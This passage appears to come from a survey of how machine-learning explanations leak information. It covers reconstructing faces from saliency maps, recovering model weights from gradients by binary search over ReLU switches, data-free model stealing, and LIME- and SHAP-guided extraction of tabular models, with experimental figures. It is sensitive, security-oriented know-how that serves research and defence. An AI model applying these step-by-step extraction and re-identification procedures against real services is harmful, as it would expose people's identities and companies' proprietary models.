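The experiments used three main datasets: 24,120 photographs of 115 people showing six emotions, 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities (CelebA), and 70,000 handwritten digits. Half of each dataset went to the target model and half to the attacker, who kept a fifth of that half for testing.

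Zhao and colleagues measured the average squared error between pixels. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images $a$ and $b$ in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The means $\mu$ measure brightness, the variances $\sigma^2$ measure contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ measures whether light and dark areas fall in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by a number close to zero. Identical images score 1.

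To measure re-identification, they trained a separate classifier to identify people from the original photographs, then tested it on the reconstructions. They also compared the classifier's internal representations of each original face and its reconstruction.

| Target model's task | What the attacker has besides the prediction | Re-identification compared with the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
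| Emotion, 115 people | One Grad-CAM map | up to 33 times as accurate |
| Emotion, 115 people | Maps for all six emotions | up to 39 times |
| Emotion, 115 people | Separate feature maps | up to 42 times |
| Identity, 1,000 celebrities | One Grad-CAM map | up to 2.4 times |

The ratios for the emotion model are so large partly because the prediction alone is almost useless to an attacker. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so an attack that improved 42-fold must have started at 2.4 per cent or less. Picking one of 115 people at random is right 0.9 per cent of the time. With predictions alone, the network drew much the same face for everyone.

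The celebrity model's prediction already indicates who is probably in the picture, so the map adds less. It adds details of how the person looked in that particular photograph. Jeong, Lee and colleagues compared the two attacks on faces in *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations* and found that the attack using maps recovered expressions and accessories that the attack using the prediction alone did not.

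The attacker's data gave him an advantage in these experiments. For the identity tasks, his half of the data must have included other photographs of the same people, because the target model could not otherwise have identified them. When Zhao and colleagues trained the attack on a different collection of faces, maps still improved the reconstructions, but less.

The quality of the map mattered too. The attack generally did worse with Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the black area around the face, and it did worse when a map was unusual for its class.

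### Imitating a map that the service withholds

Zhao and colleagues also attacked services that return only predictions. The attacker:

1. trains his own model for the same task and computes its saliency maps for his photographs;
2. sends the same photographs to the target model and collects its predictions;
3. trains a network to produce his own model's map from the target's prediction;
4. trains the reconstruction network on the predictions and these imitated maps;
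5. takes a stolen prediction, generates an imitated map for it, and feeds both to the reconstruction network.

This made re-identification up to 2.15 times as accurate as the ordinary attack on predictions. Zhao and colleagues describe the results as only slightly worse than those with real maps, and conclude that explanations create a risk even for services that don't provide them.

Their result also suggests that the ordinary attack on predictions was weaker than it needed to be. The imitated map comes entirely from the prediction, so it can't hold any information about the pupil's face that the prediction lacks. It helps because it guides the network's training towards the parts of a face that matter. Using the ordinary attack as the baseline therefore overstates the gain from real maps. A fairer estimate of marginal leakage would compare real maps with imitated ones. Where the two perform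 almost equally well, withholding the maps would protect people very little.

### What the similarity scores miss

A reconstruction may get a good pixel score mainly because its background is accurate. Suppose 60 per cent of a picture is black border, which the network reproduces perfectly, and the squared error on the face averages 0.05. The average error over the whole picture is then 0.02, which gives a similarity of 0.98 even if the reconstructed face doesn't identify the person. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by cropping their photographs closely around the face, but the emotion photographs still had a black mask around it. Oksuz and colleagues point out that SSIM has the same weakness.

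Pixel scores can also understate the harm, which is the more dangerous error. A blurred face with the wrong nose gets a poor pixel score, but a classmate may still recognise the pupil from her glasses and hair. The re-identification test comes closer to measuring this harm. However, its classifier was trained only on original photographs, so it may fail on blurred pictures that someone who knows her would recognise at once.

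## How do gradients reveal a model's parameters?

An input gradient gives only indirect clues about a photograph or an applicant, but it can describe the model exactly. This helps the rival lender, who wants to copy the scoring model and doesn't care about any one applicant.

If the model is linear, one gradient reveals its weights, and one prediction then gives the constant term. The toy lender's gradient is (0.5, −2), so those are its weights. An applicant who earns 30 thousand and has missed three payments gets 29 points, so the constant term is 29 − 0.5 × 30 + 2 × 3 = 20.

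A logistic model takes one more step. Its gradient is the list of weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so the rival divides by that factor:

$$w = \frac{\nabla p(x)}{p(x)\,\big(1-p(x)\big)}$$

Suppose a logistic model gives an invented applicant a repayment probability of 0.8 and a gradient of (0.016, −0.064). Dividing the gradient by 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) gives the model's weights, 0.1 and −0.4. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a logistic model for images of 784 pixels. To find its weights, an attacker needs either 784 predictions or one prediction with its gradient.

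### Finding the switches in a ReLU network

A neural network isn't linear, but one built from ReLU units consists of linear pieces. Milli and colleagues study a network with $d$ inputs and one layer of $h$ hidden units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,\max(0,\;A_i\cdot x), \qquad \nabla f(x)=\sum_{i\ \text{on}} w_i A_i$$

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, $A_i \cdot x$. The unit is on if the sum is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. Only units that are on contribute to the gradient, so the gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off. The gradient then jumps by that unit's contribution, $w_iA_i$.

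Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\;x_1+x_2) - \max(0,\;x_1-2x_2)$$

The attacker fixes $x_2$ at 1 and varies $x_1$, which means moving along the line $(t, 1)$.

| Position on the line | Units that are on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $t < -1$ | Neither | (0, 0) |
| $-1 < t < 2$ | $2\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ | (2, 2) |
| $t > 2$ | Both | (1, 4) |

The jumps are (2, 2) at $t=-1$ and (−1, 2) at $t=2$. These are the coefficients of $2(x_1+x_2)$ and $-(x_1-2x_2)$, so each jump reveals one hidden unit.

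The attacker doesn't know in advance where the jumps are, and finds them by binary search:

1. Choose a random line through the input space and request the gradient at two distant points on it.
2. Request the gradient at the midpoint. If it differs from the gradient at the left end, keep the left half, and otherwise keep the right half.
3. Repeat until the interval is so short that it almost certainly contains only one switch, then subtract the gradient at its left end from the one at its right end.
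4. Start again just to the right of that switch, until all $h$ units have turned up.

In the example, a search from −10 to 10 starts at the midpoint, 0. The gradient there is (2, 2), but it is (0, 0) at −10, so the left half contains a switch. The gradient at −5 is still (0, 0), so the switch is between −5 and 0. After 20 halvings, the interval is about 0.00002 wide.

The attacker can't tell from a jump whether the unit switched on or off, so they know $w_iA_i$ only up to its sign. For example, a unit $2\max(0, -x_1-x_2)$ would switch off at $t=-1$ and cause the same jump of (2, 2). Likewise, $-\max(0, -x_1+2x_2)$ would cause the same jump at $t=2$ as the real unit.

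The model's predictions determine the signs. At the point (−3, 1), both real units contribute 0, while the two alternatives would contribute 4 and −5. The model predicts 0 there, and only the real pair adds up to 0. Milli and colleagues find all the signs at once by requesting $2h$ predictions and solving a system of linear equations.

The attacker still can't tell whether the network stores a unit as $2\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ or $\max(0, 2x_1+2x_2)$, but either form works for a copy because both give the same output for every input.

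### Why gradients save so many queries

Milli and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, this algorithm recovers a network that computes exactly the same function. The number of queries is of the order

$$h\,\log\frac{h}{\delta}$$

The factor $h$ appears because each hidden unit needs its own search, and the logarithm comes from the number of halvings. The number of inputs, $d$, does not appear. With predictions alone, the attacker needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries, since the network has $dh+h$ parameters and each prediction is a single number, whereas a gradient contains $d$ numbers.

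A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters, so an attacker without gradients would need roughly that many predictions. If each binary search takes 30 steps, the gradient attack needs about 3,000 gradients and 200 predictions.

Withholding gradients doesn't keep such a network secret. Milli and colleagues show that their algorithm also works with gradients estimated from predictions, using about $d$ times as many queries. Oksuz and colleagues describe this result as comparing gradients with labels, but the theorem's prediction queries return the model's exact numerical output, which reveals far more than a yes-or-no label.

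The theorem also has demanding assumptions. It requires the hidden units' weight lists to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more hidden units than inputs, so it doesn't cover a lender's network with 14 features and 100 hidden units. It also assumes that the hidden units have no constant terms, that the attacker knows how many units there are and can submit any input, and that the service returns exact numbers. In the proof, $t$ runs from $-h^2$ to $h^2$, or from −10,000 to 10,000 for 100 hidden units. This can produce inputs that a real lender would reject, such as an application with a hugely negative income.

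### Training a copy to match the gradients

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues did not try to recover the parameters. They trained a surrogate $\hat f$ to match both the target's gradients and its predictions:

$$L(x)=\big\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla\hat f(x)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between the predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the target's architecture and had real images that were not in its training data. The table compares this attack with one that matched predictions only.

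| Target model | Reduction in queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits (MNIST) | About 1,000-fold | One gradient query matches the target's accuracy |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | About 100-fold | |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | About 100-fold | 95% accuracy after 10 queries instead of 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | At least 100-fold | 100 queries instead of 10,000 |
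| VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image networks, CIFAR-10 | About 10-fold | Measured at 75% accuracy |

The reduction depended more on the model than on the task, since it was about the same on both datasets for the small convolutional network. These figures measure the surrogate's accuracy on the true labels, not its fidelity to the target, and the surrogate's parameters may be completely different from the target's.

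Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no real images and submitted random noise. On the MNIST convolutional network, 10 gradient queries produced a surrogate with 84 per cent accuracy, while 10,000 prediction queries produced one with 71 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent, the figures were 50 and 11 per cent. A likely reason is that a classifier's predictions on noise vary little, while its gradients still depend on its weights.

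Not knowing the architecture was sometimes a greater obstacle. With gradients, a two-layer surrogate copied the logistic model using about 100 times fewer queries, but gradients hardly helped when the attacker used ResNet-18 to copy VGG11. Using VGG11 to copy ResNet-18 still required ten times fewer queries with gradients. Milli and colleagues suggest that the surrogate should be at least as complex as the target, though they found it unclear which of these two networks is more complex.

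### Stealing a model without any data

Random noise makes worse queries than real images, so *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) uses a second neural network, called a generator, to produce the queries. The generator turns random numbers into images, which the attacker submits to the target. The attacker trains the surrogate to match the target's outputs on these images, and trains the generator to produce images on which the two models' outputs differ. The queries therefore concentrate on images that the surrogate still gets wrong.

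To improve the generator, the attacker must know how each pixel affects the disagreement $L$. The chain rule splits this into two parts:

$$\nabla_x L=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat f}\,\nabla_x\hat f(x)+\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

The attacker can compute everything here except $\nabla_x f(x)$, the target's input gradient. Earlier attacks of this kind instead submitted slightly altered images and estimated the effect on $L$. If the service returns the gradient, the attacker can train the generator exactly as if they had the target model's parameters. The surrogate still learns only from the predictions, unlike the surrogate in Milli and colleagues' attack.

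In a 2024 version of the study, Oksuz and colleagues report that the surrogate reached 81.13 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, while the attack without explanations needed 20 million. With gradients, 20 million queries gave 91.61 per cent accuracy. The two attacks used closely matched architectures and training settings, so the comparison is a clean measure of what the gradients add. But even 2.5 million queries is 50 for every image in CIFAR-10's training set, and Oksuz and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean every gradient service can be exploited with few queries.

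The attack also assumes that the service returns unusually detailed output, with confidence scores and a separate gradient for every class. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is ten gradients of 3,072 numbers each. A saliency map usually covers one class and may omit the sign of each derivative.

### Do smoothed gradients work as well?

SmoothGrad made practically no difference to Milli and colleagues' attack, even with the settings that produced the clearest saliency maps. But in a Japanese follow-up by Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), also called *MEGEX*, the surrogate reached about 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when SmoothGrad averaged 25 noisy copies, and about 40 per cent when it used one or ten. In the 2024 version of the study, the attack without explanations reached 81.13 per cent with the same 20 million queries.

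This attacker would therefore have done better to ignore the smoothed gradients. Smoothing can protect a model only so much, since an attacker can still use the attack that doesn't need explanations. More smoothing helped the attacker, probably because each noisy copy gives the gradient for a slightly different image, and averaging many copies cancels some of the error.

The two attacks use gradients differently, which may explain the disagreement. Milli and colleagues' surrogate learned from real images, so an inexact gradient was one imperfect signal among others. In *MEGEX*, an inexact gradient makes the generator produce worse queries, and the surrogate learns only from those queries.

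Miura and colleagues conclude that harder tasks require more exact gradients. On pictures of clothing, the attack worked about as well with SmoothGrad as with the raw gradient, but it also worked about as well without explanations. On house numbers, even images from an untrained generator were good enough for the attack.

They also tested Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline, and the surrogate again reached only about 40 per cent on CIFAR-10. In principle, two of these explanations are enough to recover the raw gradient. With that baseline, the toy lender's income score is 15 for an income of 30, measured in thousands. Raising both inputs by 1 per cent increases the score to 15.15. Dividing the increase of 0.15 by 0.01 gives 15, and dividing that by the income of 30 gives the weight of 0.5.

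Miura and colleagues' published formula leaves out the last division, so it gives the gradient multiplied by the input. They also increased the inputs by a factor of only $10^{-8}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds away. They attribute the poor result to the tiny linear regions of deep networks, but either problem could also have caused it, so the experiment is weak evidence that Integrated Gradients protects a model.

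### What this means for large models

Milli and colleagues left open whether their exact algorithm extends to deeper networks, but part of the idea does. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) examines networks with several outputs, where the gradient is a matrix with one row per output. When a hidden unit switches, the change in this matrix identifies the unit's weights and contains information about the later layers.

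Attackers can even recover some deep ReLU networks without gradients. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an attack that uses only the outputs of a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. Such attacks have strict requirements, listed in *Navigating the Deep* (2025): the attacker must know the architecture, be able to submit any input, and receive unprocessed outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

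A service that returns only labels gives an attacker less information. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) presents a method intended for such services, but several of its stages rely on gradients, hidden activations and some of the network's true weights, which labels don't provide.

Most large language models are Transformers, and many use smooth functions such as GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) explains that these functions have no sharp boundaries between linear pieces. The gradient changes slightly everywhere instead of jumping at boundaries, so a binary search for jumps fails.

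Other methods can recover parts of a Transformer from outputs alone. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, imitated feed-forward blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with median errors below 1 per cent in high-precision tests. But they fed numbers directly into each block and read its output, which a customer of a language model can't do. Getting the same information from the whole model's output is still unsolved.

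In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete transformer block, including its attention layer. The largest block had just over a million parameters, and the copy's outputs were within 1 per cent of the original's even in 16-bit arithmetic. Each was a single artificial block that accepted any list of numbers as input, whereas a deployed language model stacks many blocks and normally accepts only text.

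Neither attack used gradients, so neither shows what an explanation would add. None of the 13 extraction studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed targets a language model. An attacker who only wants similar behaviour may not need gradients. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers cheaply imitated GPT-3.5's performance from its answers.

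The gradient attacks have not been tested on a commercial service either. Milli and colleagues call their explanation service hypothetical. Miura and colleagues name Google's as a real example, but they attacked their own models. Google Cloud plans to shut that service down in March 2027. A useful next test would be to repeat Zheng and colleagues' attack with gradients included in each reply. Their largest extractions took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter, which gives a baseline for measuring how much gradients reduce the number of queries.

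## Do LIME and SHAP outputs help an attacker copy a model?

LIME and SHAP scores describe a model less exactly than an input gradient does, but the rival lender can still use them to choose which invented application to submit next. It can also use them as an extra training target, so that the surrogate learns to reproduce the scores as well as the predictions. In experiments so far, explanations have been more useful as a training target than for choosing applications, but most of those experiments used explanations other than LIME and SHAP.

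### Choosing the next query

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, designed an attack on simple classifiers for tabular data, such as decision trees and logistic regression. The attacker:

1. starts with a few real records from each class, usually one per class if the service uses LIME and five if it uses SHAP;
2. submits a record and collects the predicted label and the explanation;
3. picks the three features with the largest scores;
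4. creates two new records for each of these features, one with a lower value and one with a higher value, and leaves the other features alone;
5. adds the new records to the queue and repeats from step 2 until the query budget runs out;
6. trains a surrogate on all the labelled records, using the same type of model as the target.

SHAP scores don't show how far to move a feature in step 4, so the attacker chooses a step size from the feature's usual range. LIME is more helpful because, by default, it sorts each numeric feature's values into bins and attaches the score to a bin. The applicant's letter might include "income between 28 and 38 thousand: −0.12", for example, and the attacker would then try values just outside that bin, such as 27 and 39 thousand.

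The attack produced close copies in several simple cases, including a logistic regression on breast cancer data after 100 queries. Oksuz and colleagues add in their later survey that copying complicated decision trees required more varied starting records, and that scores for single pixels gave too little information to copy an image model.

These results show that the whole procedure can work, but not that the explanations are necessary. An attacker who submits hundreds of well-spread records and trains on the labels alone may also get a good copy.

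### Separating the ranking from the bin edges

In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of the attack separately on six datasets and five types of model: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. They limited the attack to 100 queries for the breast cancer data and 1,000 for the others.

Magara and colleagues also measured success more strictly. The original study attacked one trained target per case, trained several surrogates on the same queries, and reported the one that agreed best with the target on the test data. They instead averaged over all the surrogates and repeated the main experiments on ten retrained targets.

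To test the ranking, they picked three features at random in step 3 instead of the three with the largest scores. Compared with random selection, the SHAP ranking changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points over the 30 combinations of dataset and model, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.77 to +1.35. The LIME ranking changed it by −0.64 points.

The individual results behind those averages varied widely in both directions. On a dataset of mushrooms, the SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 points for a logistic regression. A ranking could lower fidelity by making the attacker focus repeatedly on the same few features. If income always ranks first, the rival learns little about how the lender treats the rest of the application.

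To test the bin edges, they compared steps that start from the edges with steps of the same size that start from the record's own value. Starting from the edges added 6.66 points on average (interval 2.70 to 11.14). The gains were largest, at 15 to 41 points, on a crop dataset with seven numeric features.

The edges probably help by spreading the queries out. Suppose they are at 28, 38 and 52 thousand. From an income of 30 thousand, the attacker queries 39, learns from the reply that the next edge is at 52, and then queries 53. Together with the query at 27, these cover all four bins. An attacker who moves one thousand at a time from 30 needs 23 steps to reach 53. But an attacker without the edges could take larger steps, so this comparison may overstate the benefit of knowing them.

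Edges make little sense for categorical features. If a dataset codes colours as numbers from 1 to 10, an edge at 4 reflects only the order in which someone listed the colours. Two of the six datasets contain only categorical features.

### What a bin edge discloses

By default, LIME places the edges at the quartiles of the background data, though *AUTOLYCUS* calls these edges decision boundaries. In the example, a quarter of the lender's past borrowers earn less than 28 thousand, half earn less than 38 thousand, and three quarters earn less than 52 thousand. The applicant with three missed payments would get her loan if her income reached 42 thousand, which isn't an edge. If the lender switched to a model that ignored income, the score for income would shrink to nearly zero, but the edges wouldn't move.

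So the edges reveal something about the lender's customers but nothing about its model. The lender may still want to keep that information secret. An edge can expose one person only if the background data is very small. With five records, for example, the lower quartile is usually the second-lowest income. The bin also exposes the applicant, because anyone who steals her letter learns that she earns between 28 and 38 thousand.

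Information displayed beside the scores helps an attacker copy a model if it would change when the model changed. SHAP's base value meets this test because it is an average of the model's predictions. The applicant's feature values don't help, since they would be the same under any model and a rival who submitted the application already knows them.

A rival lender can compute quartiles from its own customers. Magara and colleagues took the 12 combinations in which the edges had clearly helped and ran the attack with edges from the target's training data, then again with edges from the attacker's own records, which came from the same population. The attacker's own edges did better by 0.71 points on average, a difference small enough to be chance.

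The attacker didn't need much data either. On the crop data, edges the attacker computed from one record for each of the 17 crops raised fidelity for logistic regression by 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges. Handwritten digits took more records: the service's edges raised fidelity for logistic regression by 18.6 points, while the attacker's raised it by 12.9 with one record per digit and 20.1 with all available records.

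The service's edges did have an advantage when the attacker's records covered only some of the classes. For instance, a rival that has kept only the applications it refused would see mostly low incomes and would place all three edges too low. When the attacker had records for only six of the 17 crops or four of the ten digits, the service's edges were better than the attacker's own in all eight combinations tested, by 5.4 points on average. The attacker's own edges were still 20.4 points better than using no edges.

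LIME can also place its bin edges by entropy, fitting a small decision tree to each feature so that the edges separate the outcomes. These edges depend on labels, so they could reveal more than quartiles do. However, attackers who used the target model's predictions for two records per class produced edges that worked about as well as the service's.

Counterfactuals reveal the decision boundary more directly than LIME and SHAP outputs do. Oksuz and colleagues describe one attack that used counterfactuals to reach about 93 per cent fidelity on the Adult data with 1,000 queries, and another that recovered decision trees exactly.

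### Copying the model without any explanations

Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called *CUTPURSE*, that never requests an explanation. It uses the attacker's own quartiles and picks features at random. Unlike *AUTOLYCUS*, it also mixes values from different records to reach regions far from the starting records, and it searches between pairs of records with different labels, halving the distance eight times to get close to the point where the label changes.

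The table shows the average fidelity, in per cent.

| What the attacker uses | Crop, logistic regression | Crop, decision tree | Adult, logistic regression | All 30 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | 38.9 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 68.8 |
| LIME's ranking, no edges | 39.5 | 39.7 | 81.3 | 69.6 |
| LIME's ranking and edges (*AUTOLYCUS*) | 80.4 | 77.6 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| Random features, the attacker's own edges | 82.3 | 77.9 | 85.1 | 76.8 |
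| The same, plus mixing and boundary search (*CUTPURSE*) | 91.6 | 89.9 | 86.4 | 80.1 |

Guessing one of 17 equally common crops would be right about 6 per cent of the time, so a copy has a lot of room to improve on that dataset. The Adult model has only two possible outputs, one much more common than the other, so even a poor copy matches it most of the time.

On the four datasets with numeric features, the new attack beat *AUTOLYCUS* by 7.0 points on average. It beat a version that received LIME's ranking but not its edges by 16.3 points, so a service that withholds only the edges would not stop it. Part of the 7-point lead comes from better step sizes, since the lead fell to 3.3 points when Magara and colleagues let *AUTOLYCUS* use the better of two step rules for each target. On the two datasets with categorical features, the new attack was 2.5 points worse.

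The comparison between the two attacks shows that better queries can make up for missing explanations. The tests that changed one part at a time are more informative because this comparison doesn't measure how much an explanation leaks.

Magara and colleagues limit their conclusions to tabular data and the default settings of LIME and SHAP. They also assume that the service returns a probability for every class, that the attacker has some records of the right kind, and that the surrogate is the same type of model as the target. They didn't test neural networks.

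Their tests also cover only the order of the scores, not their size. Two invented applications were enough to recover the weights of the lender's linear model from exact Shapley values, so a rival that used the sizes of the scores could copy such a model almost immediately.

Exact probabilities reveal nearly as much. The crop model has seven features, so in principle eight predictions are enough to solve for all the weights of a logistic regression. A rival could therefore do far better against that target than an attack that uses 1,000 queries to reach 92 per cent fidelity.

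### Training the surrogate to reproduce the scores

Predictions on a handful of records can fit very different models. Suppose the rival has asked the toy lender about two people. One earns 30 thousand and has missed three payments, and gets 29 points. The other earns 40 thousand and has missed one payment, and gets 38. The lender's real formula fits both, but so does a surrogate that ignores missed payments:

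$$f(x) = 20 + 0.5\,x_1 - 2\,x_2, \qquad \hat f(x) = 2 + 0.9\,x_1$$

For someone who earns 42 thousand and has missed six payments, the real model gives 29 points and refuses the loan, while the surrogate gives 39.8 points and approves it.

The explanation exposes the error. Measured against the average borrower, the lender's scores for the first person are −5 for income and −4 for missed payments, while the surrogate's are −9 and 0. An attacker can penalise both kinds of disagreement during training, as Milli and colleagues did with input gradients:

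$$L=\sum_x \Big[\ell\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)+\lambda\, d\big(\phi(x),\hat\phi(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between the predictions, $d$ measures the difference between the explanations, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanations count. If $d$ is the squared error, the surrogate's penalty for the first person's explanation is 4² + 4² = 32, even though its prediction is perfect.

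*Towards explainable model extraction attacks* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to image classifiers. The surrogate has shared layers that lead to two branches, one to predict the class and one to predict the target's explanation. The predicted explanation needn't explain the surrogate's own decisions. Training the second branch helps because it forces the shared layers to learn to pick out the parts of the image that matter to the target.

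The table shows how much accuracy the explanations added to the attack, compared with using predictions alone. Yan and colleagues tested four types of explanation and report the largest gains, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

| Dataset | Largest gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.45 |

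The gains on digits and clothing are probably small because models for those tasks are easy to copy from predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues consider this one of the cleaner comparisons in the field because both attacks use the same basic design.

Yan, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*, added an explanation loss to an attack that generates its own images. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack used Grad-CAM or LIME and outperformed two earlier data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. Simple changes to the explanations altered the attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 points. Either the attack tolerates inexact explanations well or it hardly depends on them, and only testing it without the explanation loss could show which.

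In one version of a third attack from Yan's group, also from 2023, the attacker derived the explanations instead of getting them from the service. This version kept part of the advantage.

### Copying a model that classifies molecules

In *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025), Ma, Feng and colleagues attacked graph neural networks, which process data made of connected points. Each graph in their experiments is a molecule whose points are atoms, and the explanation gives each atom an importance score.

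The surrogate computes its own explanation with Graph-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. The network's last layer gives each atom $v$ a list of activations $F_{k,v}$, and the atom's score is their sum, weighted by how much each activation counts towards the predicted class:

$$E_v=\sum_k w_k F_{k,v}$$

Training then compares the order of the atoms instead of the scores themselves, because different explainers use different scales. Whenever the target ranks atom $i$ above atom $j$, the surrogate pays a penalty of

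$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(E_i-E_j)}}$$

The penalty is 0.13 if the surrogate agrees and scores atom $i$ higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores atom $i$ lower by 2.

A complete ranking of 30 atoms can reveal up to 108 bits of information, while a yes-or-no label can reveal only one. This may be why a ranking helps here even though it did not help on average when used to choose queries. In *AUTOLYCUS*, the attacker uses the ranking only to choose which records to submit, not to train the surrogate.

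Ma and colleagues also use the explanations to create more training data. The attacker deletes some of the least important atoms, or changes the bonds around them, and assumes the label stays the same. This requires no extra queries, but some of the labels may be wrong.

The target got 40 per cent of each dataset, the attacker got another 40 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent was for testing. The attacker submitted 30 per cent of its molecules. The table shows fidelity, in per cent, when the service also used Graph-CAM.

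| Dataset | Simple attack, predictions only | Best of four prediction-only attacks | Attack with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 76.2 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| NCI109 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 86.0 |
| AIDS | 87.7 | 88.3 | 93.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 80.7 | 85.1 | 88.8 |

On NCI109, the new attack gains 11.6 points over the simple attack and 9.3 over the best prediction-only attack. The simple attack is the closer comparison, since the new attack reduces to it when Ma and colleagues remove both uses of the explanations. But a real attacker would choose the strongest method available, so the 9.3-point gain is a better estimate of what the explanations add in practice. Removing the explanation penalty reduced the attack's performance more than removing the extra molecules did.

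The gain depended heavily on the target. Against a graph convolutional network, a different type of graph model, explanations added only 0.5 points on NCI1, 0.6 on AIDS and 1.6 on Mutagenicity. On AIDS and Mutagenicity, one of the prediction-only attacks did better than the attack with explanations. The simple attack already reached 85 to 92 per cent fidelity on these targets, which left less room for improvement.

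The gain in fidelity also depended on the explainer. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know which explainer the service uses, but in their main experiment the surrogate used the same one as the service. The next table shows the gain over the simple attack, in percentage points, when the surrogate kept Graph-CAM and the service used a different explainer. GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the molecule that preserves the prediction, and PGExplainer trains a network to pick out important bonds.

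| Service's explainer | NCI1 | NCI109 | AIDS | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-CAM | +11.6 | +11.6 | +5.6 | +8.1 |
| Grad-CAM | +10.3 | +11.0 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| Gradient | +2.0 | +4.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| GNNExplainer | +2.3 | +3.4 | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| PGExplainer | +2.1 | +3.6 | −1.6 | +1.9 |

Most of the large gains therefore came when the service's explainer closely resembled the surrogate's. An attacker who recognised the service's explainer could try to match it, but this is harder if the explainer runs a separate search or trains a separate network, because training the surrogate involves adjusting its explanation step by step.

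Ma and colleagues also adapted two older attacks to molecules. Matching gradients, as Milli and colleagues did, changed fidelity by between −0.1 and +1.3 points compared with the simple attack. The third attack from Yan's group did worse than the simple attack on all four datasets. Both methods were designed for images, so these results may not show either at its best, but they do show that an attacker can receive explanations and gain nothing from them.

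## Which explanation methods and models leak most?

Which explanation method leaks most depends on the attack. Raw gradients help most with copying a model, but an applicant's Shapley values are far more useful than gradients for inferring that person's income. Grad-CAM maps help an attacker reconstruct a face, but on their own they reveal little about whether an image was in the training data.

Comparing results across papers doesn't show which explanation methods leak most either. Oksuz and colleagues point out that 93 per cent fidelity for a copied model, an AUC of 0.93 for membership inference and an SSIM of 0.90 for a rebuilt image measure different things. Even two membership inference results may come from different models and from attackers with different knowledge. A fair comparison requires running the same attack against several explanation methods on the same model.

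### Fifteen methods under one attack

The broadest comparison of this kind is *DeepLeak*, an audit that Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues published in January 2026. They trained image classifiers on three datasets and explained the predictions with 15 methods at their default settings. Their attacker sees only the explanations, and:

1. trains a shadow model on a sample of the target's own training images;
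2. explains those images as examples of members, and an equal number of images from a different source as examples of non-members;
3. trains a classifier to tell the two sets of explanations apart;
4. applies the classifier to explanations from the target model.

The table shows the percentage of members the attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, in the best of 20 runs with different random seeds.

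| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 45.4 | 43.3 | 80.8 |
| ProtoDash | 14.9 | 14.9 | 53.0 |
| Deconvolution | 16.1 | 48.5 | 5.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 10.9 | 45.3 | 6.6 |
| Size of the input gradient | 5.2 | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| Gradient × input | 2.4 | 24.7 | 46.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.9 | 16.4 | 43.5 |
| DeepLift | 1.0 | 11.8 | 37.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
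| VarGrad | 6.8 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| LIME | 10.3 | 10.5 | 21.5 |
| SHAP | 5.0 | 11.8 | 28.8 |
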